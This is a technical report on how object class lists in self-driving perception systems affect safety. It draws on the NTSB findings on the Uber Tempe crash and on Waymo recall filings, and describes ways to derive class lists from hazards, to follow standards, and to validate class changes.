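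Distillation mostly solves the speed problem, because the detectors of Najibi and Huang add only small layers to an ordinary lidar network. But these detectors can recognize only what lidar measures. Xia and colleagues annotated their benchmark from camera images partly because lidar alone can't detect cables and nails close to the road surface. Huang and colleagues remove the ground before grouping points, which would remove potholes too.

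False alarms matter less when an open-vocabulary detector only checks the detections of a closed-list one. Deniz and Koçyiğit used SAM 3 to check CenterPoint's boxes. They kept a box's score if SAM 3 outlined an object of the same class in the same place, multiplied it by 0.85 if the outlines there had a different class, and multiplied it by 0.6 if there was no outline. This raised CenterPoint's mAP from 59.6% to 63.0% without additional training. MVP, a detector that learned to combine cameras and lidar from human labels, reached 67.0%. The method can't add objects that CenterPoint missed, and it lowers the scores of real objects that no prompt describes.

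### Labeling recordings offline

Speed matters much less if the large model labels recordings in a data center and a smaller detector trains on the results. Vats and colleagues estimate an average cost of $0.0088 per image. The nuScenes training set has 28,130 labeled scans with six images each, so outlining pedestrians in every image would cost about $1,500. A team could split a merged class this way, for example to separate children from adults, and have people check the labels instead of drawing them.

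A detector can become more accurate than the automatic labels it learns from. In Najibi and colleagues' test, the labels scored 22.4% mAP and the detector trained on them scored 35.8%. They had seen a similar improvement for moving objects and suggested that the network averages out some of the noise in the labels. *OpenBox* (2025) describes a method for annotating a dataset automatically instead of changing the detector.

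Missing labels are harder to correct. The *OV-SCAN* method generated 319,028 boxes for nuScenes, compared with 797,179 drawn by people. An object that the image model misses stays unlabeled even if it is clearly visible in the lidar data. Unless the training code masks these objects, the detector learns to treat them as background. The *OV-SCAN* detector reached 31.1% mAP when trained on the automatic boxes and 49.8% when trained on human ones.

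Automatic labels are also least reliable for the hazards a team would most like to add. Xia and colleagues had an AI model name the objects in their benchmark, then had people check the results. The model was about 90% accurate overall, but the models they tried in 2024 had trouble identifying open manholes and wires on the road. Current models may do better, and a team could test this on the same benchmark.

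### A test against a general obstacle fallback

Comparing an open list with a closed list alone is too easy a test. A car can combine a closed detector with a fallback that brakes for any solid object in its path, whatever its class. An open list would have to do better in one of the cases where the fallback is weak:

- Objects with little height, such as a live cable, which a camera might recognize but a height threshold would miss.
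- Harmless objects, such as an empty cardboard box, for which the fallback would brake unnecessarily.
- Unusual road users, such as a horse and rider, whose movement is hard to predict without knowing what they are.

A fair test would use the same recordings, sensors and computing time for both systems. People who had not seen either system's output would choose the hazards, and the engineers would fix their prompts before seeing the recordings. The main score would be the share of hazards in the car's path that each system reported in time for the car to stop, whatever name it gave them. Both systems would run at thresholds that caused the same number of unnecessary stops per kilometer. A separate score would measure how far the predicted paths of moving objects were from their actual paths.

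None of the studies above made this comparison. OpenAD comes closest, and researchers could reuse its boxes to count detections regardless of name. But it uses selected scenes, and measuring how often a car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic requires long, continuous recordings. The open list would be safer if it found more of the hazards at the same rate of unnecessary stops. If its only advantage were better movement prediction, the evidence would support using it to name objects that the closed detector and the fallback had already found.

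## Crash investigations and recalls

The detectors in the previous sections ran on recordings or in staged trials, where assigning the wrong class only lowers a score. In traffic, the vehicle's planner acts on the class the detector assigns, and crash reports and recall filings record some of the consequences.

The best-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit had converted into a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat whose job was to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by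 Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The Tempe crash

Uber's system classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", a catch-all class for unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of following that lane. Three rules turned out to matter:

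- When an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.
- Objects in the class "other" had no goal. The system treated them as stationary, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict a crossing from their measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

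The table shows what the system made of the woman. The distances follow from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 110 m | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 102 m | other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 75 m | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
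| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her class, it discarded her tracking history, much like in the invented tricycle example earlier. Between 4.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever the class stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across the road toward the car's lane.

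The lost history explains only part of the error. The system kept the class "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had about a second of positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the class than to her sideways movement.

When the class changed back to "other", the system treated the pedestrian as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Within 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency.

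Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second because Uber feared that false detections would cause violent maneuvers. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing signaled to the operator that it had begun. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

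A rough calculation shows when the system needed to recognize the danger. If braking builds up at a rate j to a maximum of a, a car at speed v stops within

d = vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)² / (2a), where T = a/j

With Uber's limits and the SUV's speed of 19.9 m/s, d is about 42 meters. The SUV was that far away 2.2 seconds before impact, while the system was predicting a bicycle in the next lane. By the time the system detected the emergency, 22 meters remained. The next table gives the estimated impact speed if the SUV had started braking at that moment, ignoring the slight slowing already under way for a planned turn.

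| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| No pause, same limits | about 56 km/h |
| No pause, braking builds up four times as fast | about 37 km/h |
| Immediate braking at 0.92 g, which Tempe police estimated the SUV could reach there | about 0 |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because Uber limited how fast braking could build up, and the build-up would have taken most of the remaining distance. After the system had predicted the wrong path for four seconds, only much harsher braking could have helped.

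### Which causes involve the class list

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the class list, as the probable cause. It attributes that failure to a personal phone, which distracted the operator throughout the trip. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, while a video was playing, according to a streaming service's records. The NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also lists the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

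The table separates the technical and human causes by whether they depend on a class.

| What went wrong | Depends on the class? | What Uber changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | yes | newer software, which classified her correctly in a simulation |
| Each change erased the tracking history | yes | the system keeps earlier positions when the class changes |
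| "Other" had no goal, so the system treated her as stationary | yes | earlier positions now count for every class |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal | yes, but the rule never applied to her | the system can assign a goal of crossing mid-block |
| One-second pause, slow build-up, no braking to soften an impact | no | no pause, a faster build-up, braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
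| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | no | Volvo's system stays on |
| One distracted operator | no | two people per car and a camera that checks the driver's attention |

Uber's list included "pedestrian", but a person pushing a bicycle didn't fit any class well enough for the detector to stay with it, and under the system's prediction rules, each change of class made its predictions worse. Adding a mid-block crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped on its own, because the system never classified her as one.

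It is less clear why the system never chose "pedestrian". One sentence in the NTSB's report attributes this to the missing crosswalk, but the report's description of the software connects crosswalks only with goals. The published timeline gives the winning class at each moment but not the scores, so "pedestrian" might have scored close to the winning class or always far below it.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 meters away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the crash. Uber tested all its changes at once, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed to under 16 km/h before impact in the other three. Thatcham Research,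 a British testing organization, then drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. These results support the NTSB's view that misclassification should be expected and covered by a second, independent safeguard.

### Waymo's recalls

Recall filings give far less detail than crash reports. In the US, manufacturers must report any safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls mostly concern software that it has already replaced. Each filing lists the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, meaning that all of them ran the software, whether or not they failed.

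In the first case, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that one of the company's cars hit the pickup from behind in December 2023, and a second hit it a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement. In a statement reprinted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, it blames the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The class may well have been right, since a towed pickup is still a vehicle, but a model that predicts vehicles will move in the direction they face would get its path wrong.

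Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions. It calls the towing arrangement exceptionally rare, which is plausible. But two of its cars made the same mistake with the same truck, so the software may fail nearly every time it encounters that arrangement.

In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

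- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away.

The damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, it resembles the vulnerability ranks in *VOLA*, and the system could compute it without naming the object. Such a score avoids the gaps in a class list, but the car can still drive into something it has detected and rated as harmless. Waymo updated both the software and the map across its whole fleet within 16 days of the collision.

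The explanation is vaguer for chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded, without separating the two causes. NHTSA had cited seven collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when NHTSA opened its investigation. It says its fix "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions.

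Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its system not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the bus and should move. The system therefore seems to have recognized the bus, since the error came from a rule that applied only to certain types of vehicle.

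Waymo's engineers traced the behavior while analyzing a rise in incidents of its cars passing school buses, and the company released a fix outside its normal schedule. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. However, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations now under investigation came after the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. The fix may not have worked as intended, or the cars may also pass school buses for reasons Waymo did not identify in 2025.

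Two filings from 2026 concern hazards that are not objects in the usual sense, one of which is flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. TTNews places the incident in San Antonio. Public datasets tend to label a flooded street as road, but this system evidently detected the water. It failed when deciding how to respond. As an interim fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It also began work on a permanent fix.

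The other is freeway construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven more that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on a single day in May. Waymo says the system failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. A zone consists of cones, signs, machines and workers, so a detector could find every cone and the system could still fail to conclude that the lane was closed, which a longer object list wouldn't fix by itself.

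Waymo updated the software in June to improve recognition, prioritize construction zones over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which involved a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had not announced a final fix by the end of November.

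On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. As discussed earlier, a "police officer" class doesn't specify what the officer is signaling, but this car had apparently recognized the signal and then failed to keep to it. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, two weeks before the filing.

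The table sorts the explanations in the six filings from 2024 to July 2026.

| Recall | Recognition | Cost, priority or response | Prediction | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towed pickup | | | yes | |
| Utility pole | | yes | | yes |
| Chains and gates | possibly | possibly | | |
| School buses | | yes | yes | |
| Flooded lane | | yes | | |
| Construction zones | possibly | possibly | | |

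Waymo does not clearly attribute any of these recalls to a wrong class, and it does not describe any of its fixes as adding a new class. In most of the recalls, the car had detected the object, and the problem was what the system expected the object to do or how much weight it gave the object. The filings are the company's own accounts, and their short defect descriptions could omit an earlier classification error. The form has a separate field for the cause, but in all six filings it is blank or reads "not reported".

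### From cases to rates

These cases show that object type can matter in a deployed system, and the Tempe crash shows each step from a changing classification to a collision. They don't show how often that happens. To work that out, investigators would need to know how often a car misidentified such an object without consequences, and few of those events leave a public record.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they met people crossing outside crosswalks, "routinely" according to one passage of the report and "occasionally" according to another. The software must have handled many of these encounters without a crash, but in many of them it may have changed its classification of the person while they were too far away for the change to matter. Only Uber's logs could show whether it did.

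Uber's earlier incidents are also inconclusive. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. Only one of the other four involved an unusual object, a bent bicycle-lane bollard that leaned into the car's lane. Counting crashes would therefore have given almost no warning of the weakness.

The school-bus filing allows a rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars make this mistake. The cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA figures that Brady (2025) reports for NPR. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. But a car can make this mistake only when it meets a stopped school bus, and the filing does not include the number of such encounters, which Waymo may know. The 12 citations would mean a failure rate of 2.4% if the fleet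 had 500 encounters and 0.12% if it had 10,000. The citations also undercount the failures, since the first event that Waymo found led to none.

Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would, and Brady notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that they are safer. Even if the cars are safer overall, they could still handle some rare object badly every time, because the object is too rare to affect the total, just as children hardly affect a detector's pedestrian recall.

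NHTSA and the NTSB are both examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Investigators could learn more from the logs than from the filings. A timeline of the classes the system assigned and the paths it predicted, like the one from the Tempe crash, would show whether it recognized the child, and when.

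## Class lists as safety requirements and how changes are validated

The software in the Tempe crash had a class for unknown objects but no rule for predicting where they might go. An engineer would call this a gap in the specification, the written statement of what a component must do. A class list is part of the detector's specification because it determines which differences between objects the rest of the system can act on. The teams behind the public datasets based their lists largely on box counts and annotation effort, whereas a safety engineer would start from the hazards.

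### Deriving classes from hazards

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Analyzing the hazards there determines what the car must perceive and how uncertain its perception may be. *The missing link* (2021) works backward from a crash. If a car turns left in front of oncoming traffic, the analysis identifies which sequence of perception errors could have caused the turn, such as missing the oncoming car or misjudging its speed.

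Applied to a class list, this approach gives two rules:

- Two objects need different classes only if the car must act differently toward them.
- Every hazard in the operating area needs a class or a stated fallback, such as braking for any solid object above a certain height.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, applied the first rule to German traffic law:

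1. List everything the law requires of a car's driver, and the objects that each requirement mentions.
2. Give each object its full set of requirements. A bus also gets those for vehicles in general.
3. Merge objects whose sets are identical.
4. Arrange the sets in a tree, from few requirements to many.
5. Split a category where collisions would differ in severity or likelihood. Children and animals, for example, may move erratically.
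6. Add names from the law and from existing datasets, so that people can label the objects.

The law alone gave 39 categories, and step 5 added six (the paper's discussion gives a total of 49). About half of the legal categories are things a car can't collide with, such as locations, so a box detector would not output them. Trees and walls share a category until step 6. The resulting list agrees poorly with those of existing datasets.

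Mori and colleagues also looked for places where a car that is unsure of an object's category could safely assume a more general one. They found only two, because most confusions between legal categories lead directly to breaking a rule.

Their tree leaves out types of traffic sign, the state of a traffic light and relations such as an officer overriding a signal. It also ignores speed, on the grounds that speeds vary and people break limits. The earlier e-scooter calculation suggests this is a mistake, because using the wrong typical speed made the predicted position badly wrong. The first rule should therefore cover objects whose movement the car must predict differently. The table applies this version of the rule to objects from earlier sections.

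| Objects | Must the car act or predict differently? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree, wall | no | one class |
| Trash bin, mattress | no, it should avoid both | one fallback for solid obstacles |
| Adult, child | yes, a child is more likely to run into the road | two classes, or an attribute |
| Pedestrian, e-scooter rider | yes, their speeds differ | two classes, or an attribute |
| City bus, school bus | yes, where the law requires stopping for a school bus | two classes, plus the state of the lights |
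| Fire hose, live cable | yes | two classes, or a fallback that stops for both |

Nobody has tested whether a car drives more safely with a class list derived this way. The method does make omissions visible, because a hazard without a class or a fallback leaves a blank in the table.

### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

The main objection to treating a class list as a safety requirement is that nobody can fully specify a class like "pedestrian". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the car industry's standard for failures of electronics and software, which assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and then check it against the specification. A training set can't serve as that specification because it contains only some of the possible inputs. The paper also discusses an earlier argument that people learn categories like "pedestrian"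 partly from examples, so written rules capture them only in part.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes a partial specification as a remedy, with two kinds of condition. Anything that meets a sufficient condition is a pedestrian, for example a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. Every pedestrian must meet the necessary conditions, such as being under 8 feet (2.4 meters) tall. A program can check the height limit on every detection. But a seated wheelchair user doesn't meet the sufficient condition, and a rider on a tall horse would break the height limit if the bounding box included the horse.

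The objection applies more to the boundaries of a class than to the list as a whole. Waymo's eleven pedestrian rules are also a partial specification, since they settle whether skateboarders and mannequins count as pedestrians but not whether wheelchair users do. Because every definition will leave some cases open, the fallback matters most for cases near a boundary, such as the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe.

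Salay and colleagues also recommend redundant recognizers that use different models and training sets, so that disagreement reveals a possible error. This helps less with gaps in the class list, because if both training sets use the same list, both recognizers may learn to treat a shopping cart as background and therefore agree.

### What perception teams say about their labeling rules

Companies publish little about how they write labeling rules, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. The researchers then discussed the findings in a workshop with 25 people, five of whom they had already interviewed. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023)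 draws on the same 19 people, so it doesn't add to the sample.

One interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had read the same specification differently, so they gave the same type of object different classes in different images. This was a bigger problem for the team than boxes that were a few pixels off. In the workshop, consistency got 16% of the votes on annotation topics, the most of any topic, and pixel precision got none. But participants cast only 31 votes, and consistency led the next topics by one.

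Interviewees also described gaps in the specifications. One said teams can't know which classes they will want later or how they will want to combine them. Another said the rules didn't specify whether annotators should guess at a doubtful object or mark it as unclear. A third receives customer requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian, and has to break them down into feasible ones.

A later study, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), covers more of Europe. It draws on 19 interview sessions with 20 people from six companies and four research organizations. A second paper on the same interviews, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorts annotation errors into 18 types.

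Carmakers and suppliers typically write the annotation guidelines with annotators and domain experts and revise them after feedback, though several interviewees described a less orderly process. One complained of guidelines 140 pages long, and another said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every case. One team had used a class list from the United States that had no trams.

Disputes often concerned cases like those in the public manuals. Teams were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian and whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Supervisors sometimes changed a label because they read the rule differently. Annotators said they could do better if they knew what the labels were for. Problems with rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

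Rules also changed in the middle of projects, and teams sent finished batches back for correction. One interviewee couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and said version conflicts had destroyed 15% of the team's 3D point cloud annotations. Saeeda and colleagues recommend recording which version of the rules each batch followed. Without that record, a team can't tell whether a missing cart label means that no cart was there or that the rules at the time didn't require one.

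These interviews show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. The researchers chose participants for their expertise, and figures like the 15% are one person's account. The two studies also come from overlapping research groups, and each has a coauthor from Kognic, an annotation company with a commercial interest in the topic.

### What the standards cover

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is more specific than general safety standards for automated driving, such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which are not mainly about data.

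According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements and design through safety analysis and validation to maintenance. Developers look for shortcomings in the data that could make the vehicle unsafe, and plan countermeasures. They also link each safety requirement on the AI to the matching requirements on the data, in both directions. An invented example of such a chain:

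| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | The car does not hit a person pushing a cart. |
| Perception | The detector reports the person and the cart at least 30 meters away, with 99% recall. |
| Data | Annotators label the cart in every frame, and the test set has enough independent carts to show 99% recall. |

An engineer can follow the chain down to check that the data supports the safety goal, or up to see which goal would be affected if annotators stopped labeling carts.

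The hard part is choosing a number such as the 99%. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been turned into error rates for the AI component, but this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. BSI, Britain's standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), but this worked example does not address all of the document's requirements.

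*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, proposes turning each desired property of a dataset into a measurable target. Targets in large automotive datasets include a minimum number of unique objects and coverage of countries, weather and lighting. The paper also describes a common loop in which a company collects its system's errors on the road, has them relabeled, retrains the model and installs the updated version. Because labels and models keep changing in this loop, validating changes is routine work.

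ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of classes to the developer. So does OpenLABEL, a label exchange format from ASAM, a standards association for the car industry. The concept paper that preceded the standard describes how a file records objects, actions, events and the relations between them. Each object has a type, but one annotator may write "Person" and another "Pedestrian", and both files are valid. A file can link its types to an outside document that defines them. Companies that use the format can read each other's files even if they define "pedestrian" differently.

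Unlike most class lists, the format can record relations between objects. An annotator could label a person and a bicycle as two objects and add the relation "pushes" between them, without anyone creating a class for people who push things.

### The steps of a change

Suppose a team has labeled e-scooter riders as pedestrians and wants to give them their own class. A careful validation would go through these steps:

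1. Draft the definition, with borderline cases, the hazard behind it and the action the planner should take.
2. Have several annotators label the same recordings, and measure how well they agree.
3. Relabel the old data, map its labels to the new list, or label new data.
4. Train the new model.
5. Score the old and new models on one frozen test set under both lists.
6. Count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
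7. Re-tune the tracker, the prediction module and the planner's rules.
8. Run simulations, then road tests.

For step 2, raw agreement can mislead when a class is rare. Suppose two annotators each label 20 of 200 people as e-scooter riders but agree on only 12 of them. They still agree on 184 of the 200 people, or 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

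where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. Here pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. The team should look at the 16 people on whom the annotators disagreed and revise the definition before paying for more labels. The person standing next to a parked scooter is a likely culprit.

### Relabeling old data or labeling new data

*Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) studies step 3. The Argoverse team handled this step by labeling new recordings for its second version, while the Mapillary Vistas team relabeled its existing images from scratch, going from 66 classes in version 1.2 to 116 in version 2.0. Version 2.0 splits some classes, merges others and divides the old void label into classes such as temporary barrier and traffic island.

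Lin and colleagues simulated the choice with the Mapillary images. They trained a network on 2,500 images labeled with the old classes, then on 2,500 images labeled under the new list, which were either the same images or new ones. They did the same with 50,000 photographs per round from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, where the list grew from 123 broad groups to 810 species. Every network in the table started from the one trained on the old classes.

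| Training data for the new list | Mapillary, mean IoU | iNaturalist, mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old images, relabeled | 29.1% | 71.3% |
| New images | 30.4% | 73.6% |
| New images, plus old images with their old labels | 31.1% | 83.0% |
| The same, plus corrected guesses for the old images | 31.4% | 84.3% |
| Both sets of images, all with new labels | 31.7% | 84.5% |

In the fourth row, a network trained on the new labels predicts the new classes in the old images, and the old labels are used to correct or remove predictions that contradict them. The training also uses the summed-probability loss described in the section on merging datasets. This method scored within 0.3 points of labeling everything under the new list, with half as many new labels.

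Lin and colleagues conclude that teams should always label new data. Their evidence is strong for plants and animals but weaker for street scenes, where the results in the table span less than three points and the team trained each Mapillary network only once. They also assume that relabeling an image costs as much as labeling a new one. Relabeling may be cheaper when annotators only have to sort existing outlines into finer classes, as the MSeg crowd workers did.

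Old labels also help less with objects that were never labeled. A team that adds a cart class to a box dataset has to search the old recordings for carts or mask the class in them, so that training doesn't treat unlabeled carts as background. Vats and colleagues suggest a way to handle rule changes with less work, since their method takes the rules as text and needs no retraining when they change.

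Some teams can't retrain on all the old data, so their networks may forget what they had learned. *CLEO* (2024), a paper motivated partly by automated driving, defines this problem for class lists that change over time. It reports that methods designed for adding unrelated classes adapt poorly to it.

### Scoring both models under both lists

The Mapillary experiment also shows why step 5 needs both lists. The first network had a mean IoU of 37.0% on the 66 old classes, and no later network exceeded 31.7% on the 116 new classes. These scores don't show that the networks got worse, because the new list is harder and its mean covers different classes.

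A fair comparison of the old and new models needs one test set, labeled under the new list and never used for training or tuning. To score both models under the old list, the team maps "e-scooter rider" back to "pedestrian" in the labels and in the new model's output. These scores show whether the change reduced performance on the old classes. Scores under the new list show what the change gained, though the old model necessarily scores zero on the new class.

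Even then, an average can hide new errors. In the invented example below, the team counts the people each model finds in the frozen test set, using the old class list. A negative flip is a person whom the old model found and the new one misses. A positive flip is the reverse.

| People in the test set | Number | Found by old model | Found by new model | Positive flips | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
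| On foot | 900 | 850 | 810 | 20 | 60 |
| On e-scooters | 100 | 50 | 90 | 42 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 62 | 62 |

Pedestrian recall is 90% for both models. If recall for vehicles and cyclists hasn't changed either, mean recall is exactly the same as before. Yet the new model misses 62 people whom the old one found, and 60 of them are on foot. In general,

change in recall = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of objects

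so recall depends only on the difference between the two counts. A report that gives only recall can't distinguish this update from one that changed nothing.

Splitting a class can directly cause such flips. A softmax detector may divide one person's score between pedestrian and e-scooter rider so that neither reaches the threshold, as in the earlier example of a class list that was too fine.

Some flips would occur even if the list stayed the same, because training twice on the same data can give different results, as Salay and colleagues point out. The team can measure this by training a second model on the old list and counting the flips between it and the first. If that gives 15 negative flips among people on foot, most of the 60 probably come from the change to the list.

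### From flips to driving

A negative flip matters more for a person in the car's path than for one on a distant sidewalk. PKL, the planning measure from the first section, can help separate these cases. The team can run the same planner on the output of both models and examine the flips that changed the plan. If only 5 of the 62 misses changed it, engineers should look at those 5 first.

The planner has to stay fixed during this comparison. If engineers change its rules, they also change the plan based on human labels, which PKL uses as its reference, and the two scores are no longer comparable. A low PKL score also doesn't prove that the new class is useful, because a planner without a rule for e-scooter riders may drive the same way with or without the label.

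Step 7 adds that rule. The new class needs a typical speed for prediction, a confidence threshold and an entry in every part of the software that handles classes differently. Before any drive, a program can check that each class the detector can output has a prediction rule and a planner rule. Such a check would have found the missing goal for "other" objects in Uber's software.

The tracker needs particular attention because it may link only detections of the same class. If it does, a person who used to keep one track as a pedestrian may now switch between pedestrian and e-scooter rider, which breaks the track. Detection recall wouldn't show this, since the detector still finds the person in every frame. The team should compare the number of broken tracks and the error in predicted positions before and after the change.

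Replaying recordings is an easy way to start step 8, but the recorded traffic can't react if the car brakes differently. Simulation lets other road users respond, and engineers can insert the error sequences that the hazard analysis identified, such as the classifier switching between classes for two seconds while somebody crosses the road. Supervised road tests then show whether the simulation left something out.

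Results are easier to interpret when changes are tested one at a time, rather than all together as in Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash. An update can also break behavior that used to work, as the software release behind Waymo's school-bus recall did. Testing that release on a fixed set of recorded school-bus stops might have caught the error beforehand, if the simulation included the waiting car's decision to move.

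### How many examples a claim of recall takes

The team also has to decide how many e-scooter riders the frozen test set needs. If a detector's true recall is r, the probability that it finds all of n independent riders is rⁿ. To show a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the team needs a number of riders so large that a detector with only 95% recall would find them all less than 5% of the time:

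0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The left side is 0.051 with 58 riders and 0.048 with 59, so 59 riders without a miss are enough. For a recall of 99%, the team needs 299 riders without a miss. If it allows a miss or two, it needs more riders, and it has to set the number of allowed misses before the test.

| Recall to show, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
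| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A detector needs a recall well above the 95% target to pass this test reliably. With a true recall of 97%, it would find all 59 riders only 17% of the time, and with 99%, only 55% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that recall is below 95%.

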